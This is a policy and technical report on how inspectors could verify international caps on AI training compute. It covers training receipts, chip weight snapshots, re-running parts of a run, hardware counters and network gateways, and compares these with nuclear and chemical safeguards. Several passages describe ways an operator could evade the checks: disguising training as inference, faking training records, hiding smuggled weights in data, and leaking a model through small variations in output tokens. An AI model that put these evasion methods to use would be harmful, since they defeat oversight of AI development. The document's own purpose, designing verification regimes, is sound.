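A new model starts from random weights. Every later version of the weights comes with a log of the sessions that contributed to it, so the final log covers all of the model's training. If the developer interrupts the training and resumes it elsewhere, the count continues from the certificate of the saved weights. The same logs work for fine-tuning. If the developer in the earlier example merges two of its specialized versions, each of which took 8.5 × 10^24 operations including the original model, the logs would show that both totals include the same 8 × 10^24 operations. The merged model would therefore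 count as 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.7 × 10^25.

The logs would be small. Petrie and Aarne estimate 30 MB for a million sources, which implies about 3 MB for the example facility's 100,000 chips. Inspectors don't need to see the logs, because the processors can add up the counts and certify only that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations.

A developer could try to get around the count by bringing in partly trained weights disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor sample the data in advance and vouch for its hash, or that the processors accept only data that has existed for some time. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer whose runs must stop at 10^26 operations would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. The processors could accept small amounts of unexplained data as long as they keep a tally. At 17 bits per token, 17 trillion tokens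 take up about 35 TB, so a hidden model of 200 GB would make up little more than 0.5% of the data. An auditor would need about 530 random samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a piece of the model, and would also have to recognize that the piece was not text.

Receipts could also settle part of the argument over inference that serves training. If a model writes text on chips with guarantee processors and another model trains on that text, the log includes the operations used to write it. The log omits attempts that the developer discards, because nobody sends them on, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this exception. The log can also count more than a treaty intends, because it includes everything that could have influenced the data. If a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train selects the training texts for a new one, the new model could start with 9 × 10^24 operations in its log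 and have only a tenth of the cap left. The parties would have to decide which influences count, and the processors would then have to distinguish them, which is harder than counting everything.

Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large cluster. The 2025 proposal describes its mechanisms as rough sketches that may not all be feasible. Encryption, signed certificates and chips that can prove their configuration already exist, and Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing software to record how a model was trained. The guarantee processor on the data path and the shared log exist only as designs. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in processors would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They prefer modifying the network card, which could be quicker.

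Without such hardware, inspectors have to look for links in what the operator's computers send and store. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes collecting hashes of each site's traffic. Identical hashes at two sites would show that the same file had moved between them, but the operator could prevent a match by changing the file slightly on the way. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, presents a method for checking whether one language model derives from another by comparing signatures calculated from each. This could expose a run that secretly continued from an older model. However, inspectors or a trusted cluster would need access to both models, and the signatures would not show how many operations were used to turn one into the other.

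### What a model's size adds

None of these methods requires inspectors to know a model's size. They would need the size to enforce a limit on it, and it can also help them check a declared number of operations. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations for a model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D gives only 6 × 10^24. Recomputation might explain the difference, or the operator might have used the other 4 × 10^24 operations for something else. If inspectors already have a reliable receipt or a reliable bound from chip-hours, this check adds little, and they don't need to know the size.

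It is also more revealing than it looks. An operator that reports 10^25 operations and 10^11 parameters has disclosed the amount of training data as well:

D ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 170 tokens per parameter. A competitor could infer from this ratio how much more the developer was willing to spend on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can calculate the third, so a treaty that requires disclosure of two in effect requires disclosure of all three.

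Inference has a similar problem. A trained model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a regulator who learns that a service used 10^25 operations to process 5 × 10^13 tokens can calculate that the model has about 10^11 parameters without being told its size.

The parties can avoid most of this by asking for limits instead of exact values. If inspectors learn only that a run took at most 10^25 operations and that the model has at most 10^11 parameters, they can't calculate the number of tokens. Both limits hold for a model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens, and for one with 10^10 parameters trained on 10^14 tokens. A trusted cluster could check the operation, parameter and token counts against each other and report only whether they agree.

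Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, complicate both the check and the disclosure. They don't use most of their weights on a given token, so the formula requires the number of active parameters, those used for each token. A model with 10^12 total parameters might use 10^11 of them at a time. With 10^25 operations, it could train on about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, but an inspector who put the total into the formula would get a tenth of that. Disclosing only total parameters and operations therefore gives the operator some privacy, because together they reveal only a minimum for the amount of training data.

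A limit on size therefore has to specify whether it applies to active or total parameters. If it limits active parameters, a developer can add experts indefinitely. If it limits total parameters, it treats a sparse model like a dense one that takes ten times as much computation per token. Sparse models also make it harder to check a program before it runs. Petrie and Aarne note that developers can't fully describe the routing of tokens in advance, because it depends on the data, so the processors would have to log the operations as the chips perform them.

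### Reading size from hardware counters

Inspectors may be able to check a model's size without asking for it. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed counters on a chip running a language model. The number of operations and the amount of data the chip loads depend on how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The team's public code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests of two kinds of claim. The first is that a model has at least a certain size, which matters to a customer who pays a cloud company for a large model and might receive a smaller one. The second is that a model is no larger than a certain size, which inspectors would need to check under a treaty with a size limit.

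In both cases, a program searches for a model that would make the claim false but still fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails. The team tested claims set at 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size on configurations of the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen model families and on three types of chip, including the H100. For the maximum size, they also simulated an operator who splits layers into smaller calculations to make the model look smaller.

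These tests suit a treaty fairly well because inspectors need only the program's verdict, although the raw readings would reveal far more. But a method that can refute a size claim 25% too low may still miss a model that exceeds the limit by 10%. The tests with split layers used a layer width of 1,024, which is tiny by current standards. A large model also runs on many chips, so each chip's readings cover only part of it.

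*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that Wave identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Collecting Wave's detailed counters slows the chips severely, but this may matter less for checking model size, because the tests of minimum size used readings from the generation of a single token. Inspectors could take such readings at random moments and let the chips run normally the rest of the time. They would have to make sure that the operator can't switch to a smaller model when a reading begins.

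## When inspectors need code, data or outputs

An operator could misrepresent its work by switching to a smaller model while inspectors take a reading, and measurements of chip use may not reveal the switch. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for a compute cap. Some would rely on activity data and treat any unexplained chip-hours as a possible violation. Others want machines to examine weights, data and code, because a determined state could write false declarations that fit the activity data.

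### The dispute over activity data

A compute cap limits the number of operations used to train a model, so the training text and code don't affect whether the model complies. Inspectors need only an upper bound on that number, which can be rough as long as it errs toward overcounting. Seferis and Fist take this approach when they assume that a cloud customer's successive jobs all trained the same model. Scher and Thiergart go further, with slow connections that make most chips physically unable to join a large training run. In both cases, the operator can keep its code private. The equipment is also simple, and because the operator never hands over its weights, a flaw in someone else's machine can't leak them.

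But inspectors who rely on activity data usually have to take part of the declaration on trust. A power meter, for example, can't confirm that the declared work took place, so Kimpson and colleagues had to assume it. Suppose the example facility declares that 60 million of its 72 million chip-hours went to answering customers and 12 million to small training runs, but 7 million of the customer hours actually went to a forbidden run of 10^25 operations, disguised so that its power draw resembled inference. Inspectors would find no unexplained hours in the accounts, because every chip-hour has a declared use.

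Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against states determined to conceal a violation. They think most of the problem is the same under any rule, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code the operator used before machines can run the tests that the rule requires. They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors combined with re-execution. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

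In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya expects that knowing only a model's total training operations, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert AI development. But the rules Cankaya has in mind include a list of approved models and a ban on certain uses, which inspectors can't check without content. Baker and colleagues also cover many rules of this kind, so both arguments are weaker for a plain cap. Under a plain cap, whether inspectors need content depends mostly on how much error they can tolerate. They can do without it if the unexplained and doubtful chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, but probably not at a busy facility where 1.6% of the chip-hours would be enough for one.

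### Shavit's snapshots and training records

Shavit's design lets weights and data serve as evidence without inspectors seeing them. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the work, copy those weights to storage the operator controls, and calculate a hash of the copy. The chip would then either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew when a snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just before.

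The operator meanwhile keeps a record of each training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order the model received them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved during the run. The operator periodically reports the hashes of its snapshots to the inspectors, together with hashes of the records that explain them.

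Inspectors then choose chips at random from the register. They can visit the data center, or the operator can send the chips to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage. The inspectors compare each chip's serial number with the register, read out its hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can't rely on the firmware alone, since someone with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

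A snapshot works as a fingerprint of the run. Even if each weight could take only two values, the millions of weights in part of a model would have far more than 2^1,000,000 possible states. Shavit thinks it is plausible, though not proven, that an operator would find it very difficult to construct a second believable record that leads to the same weights. If so, the operator would have to explain a snapshot by producing the record of the run that the chip actually worked on.

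One incriminating snapshot is enough, so inspectors can examine a sample. Shavit gives the number of chips, s, that they need in each round of inspections:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

Here q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run. H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that can finish the run in the available time, and dividing by C gives their share of the operator's chips. The remaining factor is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot since the last round. The logarithms turn q into the number of chips required for a chance of detection p, and T_m ÷ T spreads them over the rounds that take place during the run. One row of Shavit's results is close to the example facility:

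| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Operations in the run | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | Operations per chip per day (H100 at full speed) | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Time between rounds | 30 days |
| p | Chance of detection | 90% |
| s | Chips to sample per round | About 63, or 771 a year |

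Inspectors would therefore examine fewer than 1% of the operator's chips in a year. These figures date from 2023, and faster chips require more samples because the same run needs fewer of them. Shavit also estimated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year to catch runs of 10^25 operations. If each inspector can check a thousand chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. With Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced chips, the number of inspectors would roughly double.

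Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers an operator's chance of being detected by less than 5%, because more rounds of inspection then fall within the run. Several operators could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so an international body might have to treat everyone's chips as one large stock.

The guarantee does not cover runs that end between the limit H and 2H, however, because snapshots from the first H operations show only a lawful run. Under the example treaty, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would produce snapshots that prove a violation only during its last 10^24 operations. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 7,600 samples a year to catch it with 90% probability. Shavit suggests halving H so that the guarantee begins at the original limit. This helps less under a plain cap, because a snapshot taken after 7 × 10^24 operations proves only that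 there is a large lawful run to watch. Shavit adds that missing a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may not matter much, since models improve slowly with additional computation.

Snapshots also interrupt the work. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 3,900 chips would have a snapshot about every four minutes, and the other chips may have to wait each time.

### Re-running part of a training run

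Inspectors still need a way to tell a true record from a fake. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who trained a model. The checker picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints that are k gradient updates apart. It loads the earlier one, W_i, and performs the k updates again with the recorded data. Small hardware errors prevent an exact match, so the checker accepts the result W′ if it lies within a small distance ε of the recorded checkpoint:

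‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

In Shavit's version, part of the result also has to match the snapshot from the chip.

Other researchers have since fooled the original method with fake records. An operator that wants to hide a breach of a cap is even harder to guard against, because it knows the true record and may be willing to use more computation on the fake than on the run. In 2023, Shavit knew of no provably secure method. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem.

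Rules about how developers train can make training records harder to fake. Shavit suggests that every run start from random weights generated from a short seed, which inspectors can check. This would prevent the operator from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Lawful fine-tuning would need an exception that ties it to the record of the earlier model. The operator could also commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, because much of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. Inspectors have one lasting advantage, since the operator must commit to a record without knowing how they will test it, and they can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

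Under this method, the operator has to document its small training runs as well as the few that come near the cap, because an unexplained snapshot could come from a run of any size.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system meant to let customers check that a company they paid to fine-tune a model actually did so. The company splits the model's layers into blocks, records the intermediate values that pass between them, and gives the customer hashes of these values. The customer later chooses some layers and training steps, and a protected part of a processor recomputes only those. Inspectors could use the same approach to check a large model on a small secure machine, although a state would try harder to deceive them than a company would to cheat a customer.

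### Letting content in and a verdict out

Re-execution requires the weights, data and code, which the operator won't want to show anyone. In Shavit's procedure, they go into a trusted cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage. The inspectors supply the hashes they received earlier, and the operator supplies the content. The cluster first checks that the two match, so the operator can't substitute a cleaner record. It then re-runs the chosen segments and can calculate from the record how many operations the training took. The only output is whether the operator passed or failed. Both sides might need a separate cluster for each type of chip to avoid hardware differences.

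The size of an inspection program's output limits how much it can leak. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, so a corrupt program that hid a message in its verdicts could leak only about 59 tokens of text in 1,000 verdicts. Stealing a 200 GB model this way would take 1.6 trillion verdicts. A new training method would be easier to leak than the weights, because a few hundred tokens might be enough to describe it.

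Confidential computing does the same inside a single processor, which keeps the content in a protected area and signs a statement about what it computed there. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to private data that a language model processes for several parties. The hardware signs a hash of each private input and a second statement that ties the inputs, the model and the output together. A regulator can use the signatures and hashes to check that the stated model produced the output. The system also combines hashes of all the parties' results under one signature, so each party can verify its own result without learning the others'. This could be useful if competing companies had to share an inspection facility.

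Confidential computing depends on trust in the processor's maker, however, and Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. It therefore seems better suited to a domestic regulator. For rivals, Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters are in an isolated part of the operator's own data center and receive the same inputs. A result leaves only if the clusters' outputs match, and the operator receives a copy of whatever the inspectors receive. A corrupt cluster could still leak one bit by failing on purpose to hold back the result, so the parties would agree in advance on how many faults they accept.

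Each side also has to do heavy computation on commercial AI chips that it can't fully trust. Cankaya would hide the operator's claimed result from these chips and have a much simpler device compare it with their output. A corrupted chip could then pass the check only by doing the computation correctly, because it would have no claimed result to copy.

### Recording the traffic that leaves a cluster

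Snapshots require chips with suitable firmware, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Several designs from 2026 collect the evidence from network cables instead, so operators can keep their current chips. One of these, the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues, gives inspectors hashes of the data entering and leaving a data center.

The gateway also has to block messages hidden outside the hashed data. An operator could signal through the timing of packets or through header fields that the sender can fill freely, so the gateway sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Simple optical splitters copy the light signals in the cables, so each side can check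 what the other's devices send without trusting the other's processors.

Cankaya and colleagues claim only that the gateway makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden run out of the building. The run itself can still take place, and it breaks the cap as soon as it passes the limit, even if the weights never leave. However, a model that can't leave or serve customers is worth much less to the operator. Inspectors might also infer that no forbidden run took place if the operator can reproduce enough of the recorded outputs, because its chips would have had no time left for one. But this is compute accounting again, with the same uncertainty about utilization.

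The largest remaining leak is in the answers. Re-running a language model doesn't always produce exactly the same tokens, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and the operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. If each of the example facility's 100,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, the rate they assume, the operator could smuggle out 20 megabits a second, enough to send a 200 GB model in about 22 hours. This is a worst case in which the operator controls all the answers, but it would make the gateway nearly useless against the theft of a forbidden model unless re-runs became more exact. Faking hardware failures would let an operator send only about a thousand bits a day, even at a facility twice the size.

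*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, makes this leak the quantity that inspectors measure. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. Inspectors pick an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. In the usual measure from information theory, a token that the computation predicts with probability q leaves

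−log₂ q

bits unexplained. A probability of 93% leaves about 0.1 bits, while a token chosen evenly from a vocabulary of 130,000 would leave 17. The inspectors don't need an exact match, only a total small enough that the operator couldn't have sent out anything important.

The recomputation can take place on the operator's machine inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, or on the inspectors' machine inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. In 2023, Shavit considered these proofs far too inefficient for large training runs. They look more practical when an operator must prove only a small random sample, but Cankaya still treats them as a second choice until they mature.

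Cankaya's system for MIRI places the recording devices deeper inside the data center, around groups of perhaps a few hundred chips. The operator can attach a list of what each stretch of traffic contained, and the isolated clusters check the list if inspectors ask. Customers' data and the operator's secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

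The arrangement is better suited to a ban on training, or to the part of a facility declared as inference-only, than to a cap that permits some training. Chips that serve customers can work in small groups, and the text they exchange with the outside is easy to record. A large training run spreads over many groups, so inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or record the very fast connections within it. Cankaya expects that they could record only random samples of that traffic. This system and the two related designs are also still plans. Cankaya and colleagues have yet to test their gateway in practice, and the ICML paper outlines how to build a prototype.

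### Costs, exemptions and leaks

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the same calculation can give slightly different results if the order changes. Critics can object that making re-runs match exactly would slow everything down. Cankaya and colleagues reply that many inference systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests in a batch are the same. They also cite software that DeepSeek published in 2026, whose results don't depend on the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record which requests it processed together, the software versions, the random seeds and how it divided the work among chips. These details reveal how it runs its service, so they belong in the sealed environment as well.

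Storage would add little to the cost of a facility. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a facility with 100,000 chips would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year, on hard drives that cost about 22.5 million euros. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a facility. Most of the volume is packaging that the service sends along with each token. At 17 bits each, the tokens alone would take up about 13 petabytes. Training checkpoints can take up terabytes each, but drives for a thousand one-terabyte checkpoints would cost only about 18,000 euros. Keeping the archive seems a greater concern than paying for it, because it would hold a year of answers to customers that the operator might otherwise have deleted.

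Hashes can also reveal content if the messages are short. If the gateway hashed each token separately, inspectors could calculate the hashes of all roughly 200,000 possible tokens and match them to read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Secrets may be most at risk when a check fails. A re-run can fail because the operator lied, but Cankaya points out that a random error or a flaw in the checking software could also make it fail. Under the draft, inspectors would screen millions of workloads a day. If they checked one million and one in 10,000 failed for innocent reasons, they would have 100 cases to investigate every day. If people ended up reading code in each case, the sealed machines would protect very little. Like Baker and colleagues, Cankaya wants an agreed series of steps for such cases. The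 last step should attribute the failure to error or intent, but the draft leaves the details open.

Work unrelated to AI is harder to handle. Shavit notes that climate models run on the same chips and that there's no straightforward way to tell which chips should be taking snapshots. He would therefore exempt some chips, including those for education and small research projects, until better methods exist. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the operator allows them to monitor. If the example facility exempted 5% of its chips, those 5,000 chips running at peak speed could reach 10^25 operations in 23 days, and 320 of them could do so in a year.

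The obvious remedy is to limit what exempt chips can do. Shavit suggests wiring them so that they can't take part in large-scale training, much as Scher and Thiergart do with their small groups, but some simulations also need fast connections. A trusted cluster could in principle re-run part of a climate simulation too, since it only needs the program and the inputs. It is hard to imagine a state allowing this for a weapons simulation. An agreement may have to exempt military work, but without limits on the connections, the exemption would have to stay below a few hundred chips to leave a cap of 10^25 intact. Ordinary network traffic causes a smaller version of the problem, because traffic from remote logins and file transfers leaves the building along with customers' answers. Cankaya asks engineers whether re-execution could account for all of it.

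### Violations that only content checks would catch

Inspectors need to check code, data or outputs when the operator has declared a use for every chip-hour and one of those declarations is false, or when it has hidden where a model's starting weights came from. If a developer trained all its models from scratch, these checks add nothing when its total computation stays below the cap or when slow connections keep the chips from joining a large run. They also can't find a run on unregistered chips.

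The disguised run among the example facility's customer hours is such a case. Some disguised training looks no more suspicious than inference, however long inspectors watch the power draw. But a model's weights don't change while it serves customers, so every snapshot from those chips should match the finished model. Shavit regards this as one of the easier checks. A chip that was secretly training would hold weights that match no declared model, and the operator would have to explain where they came from.

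An operator could also declare a real training run but understate its length. Suppose it declares 9 × 10^24 operations but continues to 2 × 10^25, and blames the extra chip-hours on poor utilization and recomputation. Inspectors can't refute this with activity data if the claimed inefficiency is within the normal range. Snapshots taken after the declared end of the run would contradict the declaration, because the record the operator submitted would contain no step that leads to them.

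The hardest violation to find without inspecting code, data or outputs is a run that began from somebody else's weights. If a developer secretly obtains a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and trains it for another 4 × 10^24, the total exceeds the cap. But inspectors who add up all of the developer's jobs will find only 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what the cap allows. To discover the rest, they need a training record that goes back to random weights, or hardware receipts that accompany the model.

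## Minimum-information rules in nuclear, chemical and data-protection law

A training record that goes back to random weights would be among an operator's most sensitive documents, so operators will want an agreement to limit when inspectors can ask for one. Earlier treaties contain similar limits. Nuclear inspectors have worked under one since the early 1970s, and its history is the best available evidence on whether a minimum-information rule works, because Iraq spent years exploiting the limits on what inspectors had a right to know.

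### The nuclear minimum of 1972

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. A committee open to all IAEA member states drafted a model agreement in 1970 and 1971. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes the model agreement as a compromise between states that disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be.

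Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may require "only the minimum amount of information and data consistent with carrying out its responsibilities". Information about facilities must be the minimum necessary for safeguarding the nuclear material in them. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can have inspectors study the design documents on its own premises, as long as the documents remain available for inspectors to examine again later.

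Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state or company. It may give specific information to staff who need it and to its Board of Governors, but only as far as its work requires. The Board consists of representatives of member states, so some information can still reach other governments.

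The negotiators also spelled out what the minimum meant in practice. Each state divides its nuclear activities into areas where it can measure all the material that enters and leaves. It reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month, and after each physical count it reports a balance:

Material unaccounted for = starting inventory + additions − removals − final inventory

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and then counts 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA's technical conclusion is a statement of this amount and its margin of error. Compute accounting uses the same reasoning, but nuclear accounting has the advantage that both sides of the account are in kilograms.

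On routine visits, inspectors may examine the accounts and go to agreed "strategic points", which together provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. A state can ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without watching the process.

There are even limits on inspectors' time. The allowance for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is

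30 × √E inspector-days a year

where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 kg could therefore face up to 600 inspector-days, and one with four times as much plutonium only twice as many. (The maximum never falls below 450 days for plants with more than 5 kg. Smaller ones get at most one routine inspection a year.)

These routine checks don't cover all nuclear material. They don't apply to mining and ore processing, and a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities. A state can also withdraw material for a military use that the treaty allows, such as submarine propulsion. It then has to tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of that material, but the IAEA learns nothing classified about the military activity.

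### What Iraq did not have to report

The rules worked well for the material that states declared. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement. But after the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had a large nuclear weapons program. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), annual IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had left the program virtually undetected.

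Some of the work had taken place close to the inspectors, at the Tuwaitha research center. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there, but it separated plutonium, converted uranium and operated enrichment equipment in other buildings on the site, to which inspectors had no routine access. Larger plants were scattered around the country.

Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the agreement also did not require it to declare much of the program. The table lists these gaps with the changes that followed, most of them in the Additional Protocol of 1997.

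| What Iraq did | Why inspectors did not learn of it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Used undeclared buildings at an inspected site | Routine access covered only strategic points in declared facilities | States describe every building on a site, and inspectors can visit any of them |
| Produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate | Reporting on stocks began only when material was pure enough for fuel or enrichment | States report on mines and on larger stocks of such material |
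| Made parts for enrichment equipment | States did not have to report work without nuclear material | States report the manufacture of listed equipment and related research |
| Imported specialized equipment | Exporters reported only nuclear material | Exporters also report listed equipment, every three months |
| Built large plants that were not yet running | Design information was due 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Since 1992, the IAEA has asked for this information earlier |
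| Used exempted material in secret research | The IAEA received no further information about it | States report its quantities, uses and locations |

Paragraph 8 was only partly to blame. INFCIRC/153 gave the IAEA the right and the duty to make sure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not. Rosenthal and colleagues also criticize how the IAEA used its powers. For example, it rarely rechecked plant designs and didn't systematically review public sources. A state that hid a weapons program would presumably have lied on a longer form too, but a longer form makes lying harder because the false answers have to agree with each other and with what exporting countries report.

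Under the agreement, the IAEA could request a special inspection at other locations if it considered its information inadequate. In practice, states saw such a request as confrontational, and the director general needed a compelling case to take to the Board. At least one government suspected the enrichment site at Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence, and inspectors could hardly find that evidence with the access they had.

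North Korea soon tested the same clause. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. The IAEA analyzed plutonium and dust from the equipment and concluded that there had been several campaigns. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like stores for radioactive waste, and that waste might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. When the Board demanded access within three months, North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, and the Security Council could not make it comply. The inspectors had good grounds to ask for more, but they still needed the state's cooperation.

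South Africa cooperated with inspectors after joining the NPT in 1991, letting them go wherever they thought necessary. Their questions about a shaft built for nuclear tests and about discrepancies in the country's inventory helped persuade the government to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), known as INFCIRC/540 or the Additional Protocol, widened inspections six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The IAEA's Board approved it in May 1997 as a standard text. It requires states to submit their plans for nuclear development over the next ten years. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also name any other location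 in the country and ask to take samples of air, water, soil or dust. A state that can't provide access there must try to satisfy them at a neighboring location or by other means.

The protocol retains a minimum rule in its preamble, which limits the frequency and intensity of inspections to the minimum consistent with making safeguards stronger and more efficient. Inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" check the new declarations. Negotiators also kept the equipment lists short by leaving out equipment that has non-nuclear uses as well, and they dropped an earlier IAEA proposal to have states report imports as well as exports and to verify both.

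The protocol kept the word "minimum" but allowed inspectors far more information, because the purpose had changed. The IAEA describes the protocol's principal aim as assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, and inspectors who look for undeclared work need to know about research, factories and buildings that contain no nuclear material. A minimum-information rule can therefore be no narrower than the purpose it refers to. The 1972 agreement imposed a broad duty to cover all nuclear material, but its detailed procedures mostly served a narrower one.

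The protocol binds only states that accept it, and those with comprehensive safeguards must accept all of it or none. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed such a protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2009, six NPT members without nuclear weapons but with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted it: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. NTI (2021), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, notes that the nuclear powers want the protocol to become a key standard for judging NPT members, while some other states maintain that the older safeguards are sufficient. The nuclear powers are in a weak position to insist, since the treaty doesn't subject them to comprehensive safeguards. Rosenthal and colleagues think the protocol could not have passed if the nuclear powers had not agreed to accept some of its measures themselves.

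### Chemical inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to commercial plants as well as military sites. Its confidentiality rules are in a separate *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Much like the nuclear agreement, the annex lets the OPCW require only the minimum information necessary for its work, but it regulates the conduct of individual inspectors more closely. They may request only what they need for their mandate. They must not record information they come across incidentally that is unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the inspected plant.

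OPCW staff may not disclose confidential information, even after they leave. If a state alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate, and in serious cases can waive the offender's legal immunity. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret this way can't recover its losses from the OPCW. In 2017, member states adopted revised procedures for classifying information, releasing it and handling breaches (OPCW 2017), which suggests that a minimum-information principle needs detailed rules and regular updates.

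Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state hosting an inspection may take the measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. The convention regulates this arrangement, called managed access, in most detail for challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and inspectors arrive at short notice. Part X of the Verification Annex allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present. The host can also restrict inspectors to a limited number of buildings, which they choose at random. If they may enter five of 20 buildings and one contains a secret laboratory, they have a 25% chance of choosing it.

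Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in some other way. This obligation matters more than the list of what the host may cover, because it keeps the host from ending the inspection by declaring something secret. Similarly, the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, but the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

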